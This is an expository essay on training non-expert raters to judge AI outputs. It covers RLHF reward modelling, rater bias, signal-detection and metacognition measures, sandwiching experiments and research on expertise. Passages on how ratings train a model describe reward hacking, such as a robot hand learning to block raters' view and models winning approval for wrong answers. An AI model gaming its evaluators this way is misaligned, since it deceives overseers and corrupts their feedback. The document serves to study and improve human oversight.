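# Training non-expert raters to evaluate AI outputs

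## What a rater does and which parts of it could be taught

A rater judges what an AI system produces. Some raters compare two answers from a chatbot and pick the better one, and the developer trains the model on their choices. Others grade a model's answers on a test, audit code it has written, or monitor a system that a bank or hospital already uses. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that developers rely on human judgement at every stage of making AI systems behave as people want. Yet researchers have hardly examined how people arrive at these judgements.

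Raters now often lack the knowledge to check a model's answers. They can read a proof or a diagnosis, find it well written, and be unable to tell whether it is right. Developers can hire experts, give raters better tools, or train raters. The training discussed here teaches judging skills rather than a subject such as medicine or law. It teaches raters to decide what to check, notice when their own judgement is shaky, and change a verdict when the evidence calls for it. It is far from clear that these skills help a rater who lacks the knowledge an answer draws on.

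### How ratings train a model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break into three steps. The developer first samples outputs from the model and collects human verdicts on them, often as a choice between two answers. Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model that takes an answer and returns a score, and adjusts it until its scores reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible. For paired comparisons, developers commonly assume that

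$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where r(A) is the score of answer A. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means that raters choose A about 88% of the time. In the last step the model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the model towards answers that score well. Raters never see most of these answers. The reward model stands in for them.

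Suppose that answer A is right, answer B is wrong but reads better, and 100 people compare the two. If each has a one-in-five chance of choosing wrongly out of haste, about 80 choose A, and the best-fitting scores for this pair put A ahead by ln(80/20), or about 1.4. These mistakes shrink A's lead but don't reverse it. If instead 70 of the 100 choose B because they share a misconception, B leads by ln(70/30), or about 0.85, and hiring more raters from the same population only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards B and anything else the reward model scores similarly.

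Casper and colleagues describe raters who watched flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The raters could not tell whether the hand was reaching the object or was merely in front of it, and the robot learned to put its hand in their line of sight. In text, raters who want answers that satisfy certain constraints can collectively drift towards preferring evasive ones. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in their workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, point to more general distortions that psychologists have documented for decades, such as anchoring (a number seen earlier pulls a later estimate towards it) and satisficing (a person stops searching at the first option that seems good enough).

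Leaving out the reward model does not help. Direct preference optimisation trains on the comparisons themselves, and constitutional AI relies on written principles. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects to both, as it does to RLHF, because each optimises a proxy that may fail to capture what people wanted. Where the proxy is approval, a model can learn to win approval for wrong answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concludes that on hard-to-supervise tasks "human approval does not indicate correctness".

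### Who the raters are, and who counts as a non-expert

Casper and colleagues describe the workforce behind the first chatbots, drawing on papers that developers published in 2022. About half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were aged 25 to 34. Employers often paid by the example, which gave raters a reason to work less carefully.

Developers have since turned to specialists for part of the work. In 2025 OpenAI had 262 physicians write the marking criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical answers. For GDPval, a test with tasks from 44 occupations, it had professionals from those occupations compare a model's work with a human's without knowing which was which. These are tests, but recruiting firms such as Mercor also supply developers with doctors and lawyers to write and grade training material.

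*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) holds that crowds of non-specialists do well at simple image labelling and at sorting texts by sentiment, but fail at tasks that require domain knowledge, meaning the facts, concepts and methods of a field. Its examples are judging whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound and whether health advice is clinically appropriate. If this is always true, teaching non-specialists to judge more carefully would be wasted on the tasks where developers most need help.

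Hiring specialists does not solve the problem, because each specialist knows only one field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) observes that experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder, so there may be no single person who can answer a question that spans several fields. A narrow expert can often still rule out an option that falls within their own field, and the paper uses these rejections both to estimate a model's accuracy and to train the model.

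A "non-expert" is therefore someone who lacks the domain knowledge to produce or check the answer to a particular task unaided. A cardiologist is a non-expert when rating a tax memorandum, but not when rating an interpretation of an electrocardiogram.

The EU AI Act also legally requires organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

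### Metacognition

Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking and control over it. The developmental psychologist John Flavell set out the idea in the 1979 article *Metacognition and cognitive monitoring*. In one experiment he described, children studied a set of items until they felt sure they could recall all of them. The older children were usually right, while the younger ones usually overestimated how well they had learned the items.

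In 1990, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens distinguished an object level, where a person does the task, from a meta-level, which holds the person's picture of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow of instructions back down, such as "read that again" or "stop here".

A rater's work involves both monitoring and control. *Planning* is control before the verdict, when the rater decides what to check, how, and in what order. *Monitoring* is assessing, during the task, how likely one's own judgement is to be right. *Revising* is also control, and means changing a method or a verdict because monitoring or new evidence calls for it.

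Experts who can judge an AI system's outputs do not automatically know which ones to check. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers asked groups of domain experts to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing marks, but soon saw that this was hopeless. They then proposed checking a subset, chiefly tests with zero or full points and tests with unusual answers, because they expected the system to do worst on those.

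### A worked example

A rater with no training in statistics or medicine has to judge a model's explanation of a drug trial, which appears on the screen next to the trial's published summary. The trial, invented for this example, has 2,000 patients on the drug and 2,000 on a placebo.

| The model's explanation | The published summary | What a rater needs to see the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Patients took the drug for five years. | Three years | Care |
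| The drug cut heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 14%. | Main outcome: 120 patients on the drug, 140 on placebo; risk ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.09 | Statistics |
| It also cut hospital admissions for heart failure by a third, which proves that it protects the heart. | 40 patients against 60; one of twelve secondary outcomes | Statistics |
| Side effects were minor. | Raised blood potassium in 120 patients against 40 | Medicine |

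The 14% is correct arithmetic, since 120 is 14% less than 140. But the confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, includes 1, the value for no effect, so the trial has not shown that the drug does what the explanation claims. The heart-failure result is weaker than it looks because it is one of twelve outcomes. If the drug did nothing and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test for significance would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Too much potassium in the blood can disturb the rhythm of the heart, so "minor" may be badly wrong.

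A rater who plans splits the explanation into separate claims, asks which would mislead a reader most if false, and compares those with the summary before forming an overall impression. This takes only care, and it catches the five years but not the confidence interval, because raters don't list checks they have never heard of. A statistician could add "Does the interval include 1?" to the list, and answering that also takes only care. So a good checklist moves some faults, at least the ones its author foresaw, from the statistics row to the care row.

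In monitoring, the rater asks what their confidence rests on. Here it rests on most of the numbers matching and the prose being clear, which are weak evidence that the conclusion follows. A careful rater also notices that they cannot explain what "95% confidence interval" means, which is a reason to trust their verdict less. Noticing an unfamiliar term requires no knowledge of statistics. Gaps in understanding the side effects are harder to notice. "Minor" is an ordinary word and a little extra potassium sounds harmless, so a rater without some medical knowledge has no sense of having missed anything.

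Suppose the rater has approved the explanation, and a colleague objects that the confidence interval for the main result includes the possibility of no effect. Rereading the summary and reconsidering the verdict takes care and perhaps some humility, but the rater needs statistics to decide whether the objection is sound. If the colleague explains confidence intervals well enough for the rater to decide, the rater has gained domain knowledge, which is different from learning to revise a verdict. A rater without that knowledge can still lower their stated confidence or pass the case to someone who has it.

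Steps that need only care can still be hard. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people had unlimited time to check a model's summaries of passages and missed over half of the critical errors.

### The question in the research agenda

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has asked psychologists how a developer can get good outputs from a model by training it on the judgements of raters who have less expertise on the task than the model does. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a part of its research agenda, assumes that the outputs have a true quality that somebody could in theory know, and that the raters express preferences about them.

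AISI treats this as a problem of mechanism design, which means arranging the rules so that imperfect judges still produce a good outcome. Human metacognition is one of the resources it hopes to use. One proposal is to give a verdict more weight in training when the rater is more confident, or to give less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Monitoring would then be useful even when the rater cannot repair the verdict. In the trial example, an honest "I am not sure about this one" would keep a mistaken approval from counting in full. A mistaken approval given with full confidence would still count in full, and the potassium is likely to lead to one.

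Most of the agenda's questions are about how to improve the arrangements around raters as they are, but one is whether people can learn how much time a choice deserves. According to research that AISI cites, the best policy is to decide quickly when a choice is either very easy or very hard, since long thought adds little in either case. This is harder than it sounds for non-experts, who would have to recognise that an answer is beyond them without working through it first. Other questions concern revision, including whether raters who get help from an AI assistant ignore it or follow it uncritically.

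Voudouris and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision. The first four are biased and context-sensitive judgement, plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, and limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. The fifth is "expertise-limited verification", which means that people can verify an answer only as far as their expertise reaches. Training in planning and monitoring is obviously relevant to bias and attention. It is much less clearly relevant to the fifth bottleneck, because there raters lack knowledge.

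### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* lists expertise, cost and time as factors that may limit the human judge. The methods generally reduce a hard question to easier ones that a person can answer. For example, an AI assistant might point the rater to a confidence interval and explain it. In a debate, two models argue for opposite conclusions and the rater decides which model won.

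Nobody knows how far this can go. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith doubts that such techniques would let average workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, evaluate new research in string theory. That is an extreme case, and a drug trial is much closer to what a non-expert with patience can follow.

Sandwiching is an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed in 2021. It is named for the model's position between the non-experts, who know less than it does about the task, and the experts, who know more. The non-experts supervise the model by some method, without help from the experts. The experimenters then have the experts score the result, or check it against answers already known to be correct. The alignment team at UK AISI describes sandwiching as testing whether a person and a model together can match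 a more expert person. To test a training course, experimenters would randomly assign some of the non-experts to the course and compare their scores with those of the rest.

The design works only on tasks where somebody can score the answers, and better experiments cannot remove this limit. AISI warns that such tasks may be unusually easy to supervise, so a method could succeed on them and still fail where no expert can check the answers.

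## How to tell whether a rater judges well

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and an experimenter has a key that marks 80 as right and 20 as wrong. Three raters each accept or reject every answer without seeing the key.

| Rater | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| B | 12 | 8 | 84% |
| C | 12 | 20 | 72% |

Accuracy is the share of a rater's verdicts that match the answer key. Rater A accepted every answer, perhaps without reading any, and scored 80% because the model was right 80% of the time. That was still higher than the score of Rater C, who found 12 errors. If the model had been right 95% of the time, A would have scored 95%. If half the answers had been wrong and the raters had accepted correct answers and caught errors at the same rates as before, A would have scored 50%, C about 68%, and B 75%.

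Always accepting is therefore the baseline for any rater. C falls below it but can still be useful. C stops 12 errors but discards 20 good answers, which is worthwhile if letting an error through does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as discarding a right answer. That is probably true in a pharmacy. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* points out that a false alarm about a pill may cause a minor disruption, while a miss can lead to a dispensing error.

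### Hits, false alarms and d′

Accuracy mixes up how well a person can tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily they reject. Signal detection theory separates the two, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study people who oversee AI. The signal is an error in the output. A rater's *hit rate* H is the share of wrong answers that they reject, and their *false-alarm rate* F is the share of right answers that they reject. Their sensitivity is

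$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the rater some impression of how wrong it is. These impressions vary, but wrong answers seem worse on average. The theory models the impressions as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The rater rejects every answer that seems worse than some threshold, called the criterion. Moving the criterion raises or lowers H and F together but doesn't change d′.

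B has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, so B's d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. C has the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 0.25, so C's d′ is 0.25 + 0.67, or about 0.9. A rater who rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero.

d′ is undefined for Rater A, because z(0) is minus infinity. *Discrimination in measures of knowledge monitoring accuracy* (Was, 2014), a study of how well 361 students knew which words they knew, left out two students because their hit rate was exactly 1. Another common remedy is to add half a rejection to each count and one answer to each total, but this would give A a d′ of about 0.5 merely because the set contains fewer wrong answers than right ones. It is safer to report A's two rates as they are.

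Now suppose somebody warns B that the model is unreliable. B becomes more suspicious, and rejects 17 of the 20 wrong answers and 25 of the 80 right ones. B's hit rate has risen from 60% to 85%, but d′ is still about 1.5, and accuracy has fallen to 72%, the same as C's. Reporting the hit rate without the false alarms would make this look like a large improvement.

### When training only makes people suspicious

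Researchers who train people to spot fake news have run into this problem. In *Bad News*, a browser game that over a million people have played, players spread misinformation themselves and so learn its techniques, such as emotional language and fake accounts. The early evaluations asked players how reliable various headlines were before and after the game, and fake headlines got lower ratings afterwards. *Good News about Bad News* reported an effect of d = 0.60 in a randomised experiment. (This is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and has nothing to do with d′.)

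A player who has learned to distrust every headline will also give fake ones lower ratings. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) describe a reanalysis in which two of them measured discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, separately from the general tendency to disbelieve. In all but two cases, the game made players more sceptical without improving their discrimination. For the experiment that had reported 0.60, the gain in discrimination was d = 0.09, which could easily be chance, while the shift towards scepticism was 0.47. A few later experiments found small gains in discrimination, at most 0.19.

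Most people see more true news than false, so general scepticism can easily do more harm than good. The same is true for a rater evaluating a model that is usually right.

### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Raters can also say how confident they are in each verdict. UK AISI's proposal to give confident verdicts more weight in training works only if raters are right more often when they are more confident. For example, two more raters, D and E, might each get 70 of 100 verdicts right. D says "70%" every time. E says "90%" on 50 verdicts, of which 45 are right, and "50%" on the other 50, of which 25 are right.

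Both are perfectly *calibrated*, since their stated confidence matches the share of their verdicts that are right. But only E has any *metacognitive sensitivity*, the ability to give right verdicts more confidence than wrong ones. Suppose the developer can pay an infallible expert to redo half of a rater's 100 verdicts. If the rater is E, the developer sends the expert the 50% group and ends up with 95 right verdicts. If the rater is D, the developer can only choose at random and ends up with about 85.

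The Brier score combines the two properties. For each verdict, it takes the stated probability f and the outcome c, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, and averages the squared gaps:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better. D scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. E scores 0.09 on the confident half and 0.25 on the other, for an average of 0.17. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, show how to split the score into three parts:

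$$\text{Brier score} = O + C - R$$

O depends only on accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both raters. C measures miscalibration and is zero for both. R, or resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. D used only one level, so D's R is zero. E's accuracy was 20 points above average at one level and 20 points below at the other, so E's R is 0.2² = 0.04.

A rater with a poor Brier score can still be useful. Fleming and Lau imagine a person who is right 60% of the time, and who says "90%" whenever she is right and "80%" whenever she is wrong. She is badly overconfident, and her Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.24 she would get by saying "60%" every time. Yet her confidence perfectly separates her right answers from her wrong ones, so anyone who noticed the pattern could throw out the 80% answers.

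Whether calibration or metacognitive sensitivity matters more depends on how a developer uses raters' confidence. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar disagreement among researchers who study doctors. Some regard overconfidence as the main problem. Others reply that doctors rarely need to estimate their overall error rate, and instead need to recognise the patients for whom they should slow down. Raters who pass difficult cases to an expert are in a similar position, so metacognitive sensitivity is probably more important for them. But calibration also matters if the rule is to pass on anything below 80% confidence, because an overconfident rater will pass on too few cases.

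Fraundorf and colleagues also warn that researchers can't measure calibration with labels such as "somewhat confident". Nobody can say how often a somewhat confident person should be right, so raters have to state a probability.

### Meta-d′ and metacognitive efficiency

The area under the type 2 ROC curve, or AUC2, is one simple measure of metacognitive sensitivity. It is the chance that a rater was more confident in a randomly chosen right verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUC2 is 0.5 for D, whose confidence never varies, and about 0.74 for E.

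AUC2 also rises when the task gets easier. A rater who guesses on every answer will get some right by luck, but can't tell which ones. A rater with better evidence can tell more often, because answers that seem clearly wrong usually are wrong, and mistakes cluster among the answers that seemed borderline. An ideal rater would have no bias towards accepting or rejecting, and their confidence would draw on all the evidence behind each verdict. At a d′ of 1, this rater is right 69% of the time and has an AUC2 of about 0.66. At a d′ of 2, accuracy rises to 84% and AUC2 to about 0.80, even though the rater is no better at using the evidence to judge their own verdicts.

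A course that taught raters some statistics would make their verdicts on drug trials more accurate, and this would raise AUC2 even if they had learned nothing about monitoring their own accuracy. To avoid this problem, experimenters can give the trained group harder questions, so that both groups are equally accurate, or correct for the difference in accuracy.

Meta-d′ makes the correction possible. The experimenter looks at how a rater's confidence was distributed over right and wrong verdicts, and asks what d′ an ideal rater would need to produce that pattern. The answer is the rater's meta-d′. It has the same units as d′, so the experimenter can divide one by the other:

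$$\text{metacognitive efficiency} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

If B, with a d′ of 1.5, had a meta-d′ of 1.05, B's efficiency would be 0.7, where 1 is ideal. In Fleming and Lau's terms, B would have lost 30% of the evidence behind their verdicts by the time they rated their confidence.

Dividing meta-d′ by d′ corrects fairly well for task difficulty. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on existing data from tasks with two possible answers. From the hardest condition to the easiest, AUC2 rose by 2.29 standard deviations and uncorrected meta-d′ by 2.47. The ratio fell by only 0.18, a slight overcorrection.

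Skipping the correction for d′ can even reverse a comparison. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, had language models classify sentences and rate their own confidence. Mistral's model had a lower AUC2 when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing than DeepSeek's had when judging whether sentences were positive or negative. Mistral's model was the more efficient of the two, but it looked worse because its d′ was lower.

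Efficiency is unreliable when d′ is close to zero, as it may well be for non-experts judging work that is too hard for them, because dividing by d′ then produces wild values. The method also assumes a choice between two options, so it suits "accept or reject" better than a mark out of ten. Rahnev found that the measures were far too noisy with 50 verdicts per person and became consistent within a session at about 100. If each verdict takes half an hour, 100 verdicts would take each rater 50 hours. Even with 400 verdicts, people's efficiency on one day poorly predicted their efficiency on another (a correlation of 0.42). The measure is therefore better suited to comparing the average efficiency of two groups than to picking out individual raters.

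### What a sound test of training needs

A sound test of a course for raters needs known answers, a control group, errors at a realistic frequency, a comparison with accepting every output, subjects the course did not cover, and a second test some time later. If any of these is missing, researchers can easily mistake something else for better judgement.

An overconfident rater can pass for an expert unless their ratings are checked against known answers. Asking raters whether they have improved is no substitute for this check. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* compared people's answers to a questionnaire about how well they monitor their own thinking with their confidence on a test of abstract reasoning. People who rated their monitoring more highly tended to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

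The control group matters because people change between two tests even if nobody teaches them anything. In one experiment that Seabrooke and colleagues list, *Bad News* players became much more sceptical (d = 1.40), but people who hadn't played also became more sceptical (d = 0.55). The second test may also be easier than the first. One of the two cases in which *Bad News* seemed to improve discrimination was a study of 1,002 people in India, with an effect of 0.45. They all saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it. When Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian adults and reversed the order of the sets for about half of them, the effect shrank to 0.04. They recruited fewer people, and recruited them differently, so the order of the headlines may not fully explain the difference.

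Errors should be about as common in a test of raters as in their real work. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. The teachers could see which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could work out that the fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. When the grade was too harsh, teachers who believed that an AI had assigned it ended up 22% further from the fair grade than those who believed a colleague had. The experimenters assigned these labels at random, so the comparison is sound. But every grade was wrong, so the experiment cannot measure how often teachers change a correct grade (the false-alarm rate), and a teacher who changes every grade on principle would have looked vigilant.

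A test in which wrong answers are as rare as in real use requires a lot of rating, because most of the answers are right and can't be used to measure the hit rate. With only 20 wrong answers, each rater's d′ has a standard error of about 0.3, so even the gap between B and C could be due to chance. The experimenters therefore need many raters or many more answers.

Even people with medical training can do worse than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. In an experiment reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. In the first block of ten recordings, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants 81%. A course that raised their score to 88% would have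 looked like a success but still left them less accurate than the AI alone.

When the AI's accuracy then dropped to 60%, 50% and finally 0%, participants did better than the AI but worse than participants who classified the same recordings before seeing its advice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight might count as successful if people with the AI either outperform the AI alone or do no worse than people alone. A training study should make both comparisons, because how hard it is to outperform the AI alone depends on how reliable the AI is.

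Experimenters need to test raters on new topics to tell judging skill from domain knowledge. Raters who practise on drug trials may do better on the next drug trial only because they have learned what a confidence interval is. If they have learned to plan and monitor their work, they should also do better on a contract or a piece of code. Here too, experimenters have to allow for differences in raters' accuracy. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* warns that people who do well at two tasks can appear to have good metacognition in both simply because measures such as AUC2 rise with performance.

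Finally, the gains may fade. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* describes a randomised trial in which a five-day game improved players' ability to recognise misinformation, but the improvement had gone by the follow-up. According to *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, the effects of *Bad News* lasted for up to 13 weeks if players received regular reminders. Those effects included the general scepticism described above, so it is unclear how long any real gain in discrimination would last.

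## What experts know about their own thinking that novices do not

A course for raters has to teach something that good judges have and poor judges lack, and research on experts may show what that is. Since the 1970s, psychologists have compared experts with novices, often in subjects such as physics and chess where a researcher can score the answers. Experts often judge a problem, or their own attempt at it, better than novices do. A course could teach this skill to people who know no physics if it comes from habits, such as stopping to ask whether a step makes sense, but would have to teach physics if the skill comes from knowing the subject.

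### What physicists see in a problem

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook mechanics problems, each on its own card, to eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The participants grouped the problems they would solve in a similar way. They had no pencil or paper, so they couldn't work out the solutions first.

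The two groups made about the same number of piles (8.4 and 8.6 on average), and each group's piles barely changed when it repeated the task. But the groups put different problems together. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two about blocks on a slope. Six of the PhD students paired two problems that looked nothing alike but both called for the conservation of energy. The PhD students were also slower, taking 45 seconds a card compared with the undergraduates' 30, perhaps because they had to work out which law applied before they could choose a pile.

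Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the relevant law varied separately. Two of the problems mentioned energy but were solved using conservation of momentum. A student who had taken one mechanics course put both under "Conservation of Energy". A non-expert rater could easily make the same mistake with an answer that uses the right vocabulary for the wrong argument. However, this part of the work had only four participants: one beginner, one fourth-year undergraduate who grouped the problems by a mix of laws and objects, one PhD student and one professor. Even the PhD student disagreed with the researchers about four of the 20 problems.

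Two graduate students and two novices had three minutes each to say everything they knew about topics such as inclined planes. All four could describe the slope, the friction and the block, but the graduate students also said which laws applied and when. Nearly half of their remarks about the conservation of energy concerned the conditions for using it, for example that the calculation changes if the slope is rough. The novices made one such remark between them. A rater who knows the conditions for using a law knows to check them in an answer that relies on it.

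Chi's group also tested whether students could tell how hard a problem was before they solved it. Six undergraduates and six graduate students rated 20 problems from 1 to 5 and circled the words that helped them decide. On 19 of the 20 problems, both groups circled the same key words. But the graduate students' ratings were more accurate, and they more often explained their ratings by the law that the words indicated. Undergraduates were more likely to mention that a problem was long or abstractly phrased, or that they had never done one like it. The undergraduates had found the right words but didn't know what followed from them, so a checklist telling them to underline the key terms would have added nothing. One weakness of the study is that the researchers judged each problem's difficulty themselves instead of counting how many people got it wrong.

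Comparing eight people with eight others can also make each group look more uniform than it is. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated Chi's sorting task with three large classes, partly with the original problems. They found that expertise varied much more among the beginners than Chi's study had suggested, and that some people who have taken one course already sort by principle.

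### The Dunning–Kruger claim

The sorting studies suggest that knowing a subject is part of what lets a person judge a problem in it. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, made a more general claim, which has four steps:

1. Doing a task well requires certain knowledge. To write a correct sentence, for example, a person needs to know some grammar.
2. Telling whether somebody has done the task well requires the same knowledge.
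3. People who do the task badly usually lack this knowledge.
4. So people who do the task badly can't tell that they have done it badly.

Kruger and Dunning called this a "dual burden". The argument alone doesn't imply that poor performers will *over*estimate themselves, since someone with no idea how they did could just as easily guess too low. It must also assume that people start with a favourable opinion of themselves and keep it until they see evidence against it.

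The second step covers judging other people's work as well as one's own, so it applies directly to raters. In one study, Kruger and Dunning had students grade other students' grammar tests. Students who had done badly on the test themselves graded less accurately than those who had done well.

In the better-known result, which Ehrlinger (2008) recounts in a follow-up study, students who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of grammar, logic and humour tended to think they had outscored more than 60% of their peers. High scorers underestimated how they ranked, but by a smaller margin. Kruger and Dunning attributed this underestimate to the false-consensus effect, in which people who find a test easy assume that everyone else does too (Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024, *Study Report*).

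People also misjudge their own scores when they aren't asked to compare themselves with others. In *Dunning-Kruger effects in reasoning*, Pennycook, Ross and colleagues used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The people who made the most errors overestimated their scores by a factor of more than three.

Kruger and Dunning's last study is the most important one for training. Participants took a logic test built on the Wason selection task. A typical version shows four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The participant must say which cards to turn over to test the rule. Many people choose the vowel and the even number. The right choice is the vowel and the *odd* number, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the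 rule.

After the test, participants estimated how well they had done. Half of them then had a short lesson in this kind of logic, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then reviewed their own test and marked which answers they thought were right. Low scorers who had taken the lesson gave much lower and more accurate estimates of their performance than before, and were better at spotting their mistakes. Low scorers who hadn't taken it kept overestimating themselves.

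A few minutes of teaching improved people's monitoring, but the lesson taught the same logic that the test covered. This supports the claim that people need to know a subject to see their mistakes in it, and gives no reason to think that a course could improve their monitoring without teaching the subject.

### How much of the effect is statistical

Critics reply that the pattern in the self-ratings would appear even if low scorers were no less self-aware than anyone else. If everyone guessed their percentile at random, the average guess in every group would be 50. People in the bottom quarter, who are on average at the 12.5th percentile, would overestimate themselves by an average of 37.5 points, and people in the top quarter would underestimate themselves by the same amount. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which people who are extreme on one measure are on average less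 extreme on another that is only loosely related to it. The essay *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* argues that the usual graph plots the gap between guess and score against the score, so the score is on both axes and some relationship is guaranteed.

People don't really guess at random, and their average guess is well above 50. An invented rule comes closer to the data:

$$\text{guess} = 66 + 0.2 \times (\text{actual percentile} - 50)$$

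Suppose everyone guesses their percentile on a test using the same rule: guess = 66 + 0.2 × (actual percentile − 50). The 66 represents the better-than-average effect, people's general tendency to think they are better than most, and the 0.2 means that guesses depend only weakly on performance. People in the bottom quarter would guess 58.5 on average, 46 points too high, and people in the top quarter would guess 73.5, 14 points too low. This is roughly the pattern Kruger and Dunning found, even though everyone follows the same rule. Luck on the test exaggerates the pattern, because the bottom quarter includes some competent people who had a bad day and whose high opinion of themselves is partly justified.

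Pennycook's result is open to a similar objection. Someone who solves one of eight puzzles can overestimate their score by seven but underestimate it by only one.

Kruger and Dunning reply mainly by pointing to the logic lesson. It came after the test, so it couldn't change anybody's score, and regression to the mean would have affected the half who took the lesson as much as the half who didn't. In a follow-up, Ehrlinger, Kruger, Dunning and others also found that low scorers still overestimated themselves when paid for accuracy, and that correcting for the unreliability of the tests didn't remove the effect. These are good replies to the claim that the whole effect is an artefact, but they don't settle whether low scorers are worse at noticing their own errors or whether everyone makes the same flattering guess and low scorers just fall further below it.

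In 2021, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths built a mathematical model of how people estimate their own scores. In the model, people start with an expectation of how good they are and combine it with their impressions, sometimes mistaken, of whether they got each question right. Low scorers overestimate themselves even if everybody is equally good at judging whether their answers are right, because everybody relies partly on their initial expectation. A second version of the model assumes that less able people are also worse at judging their answers. This version fitted the results better when the researchers repeated the grammar and logic studies with several thousand people.

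Suppose a person gets 5 of 20 questions right. If they can tell whether an answer is right 90% of the time, they will think they got about 6 right (4.5 of the 5 right answers and 1.5 of the 15 wrong ones). If they can tell only 60% of the time, they will think they got 9 right, even if they have no bias toward thinking they did well.

Regression to the mean and general self-flattery probably account for much of the famous gap, but low scorers do seem to be worse at noticing their own errors. They may still be monitoring themselves as well as anyone could, since even an ideal rater notices fewer of their own mistakes when the evidence behind each verdict is weak.

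### Experts who overrate themselves

Knowing more about a field does not always make people better at judging how well they understand a text in it. In 1987 Arthur Glenberg and William Epstein had physics and music students read texts from both fields, rate how well they had understood each one, and answer questions on it. Serra and Shanks (2023) report in *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* that the more expertise people had in a field, the less their ratings distinguished the texts they had understood from those they hadn't. Glenberg and Epstein thought people were rating themselves as physicists or musicians instead of rating their grasp of the particular text.

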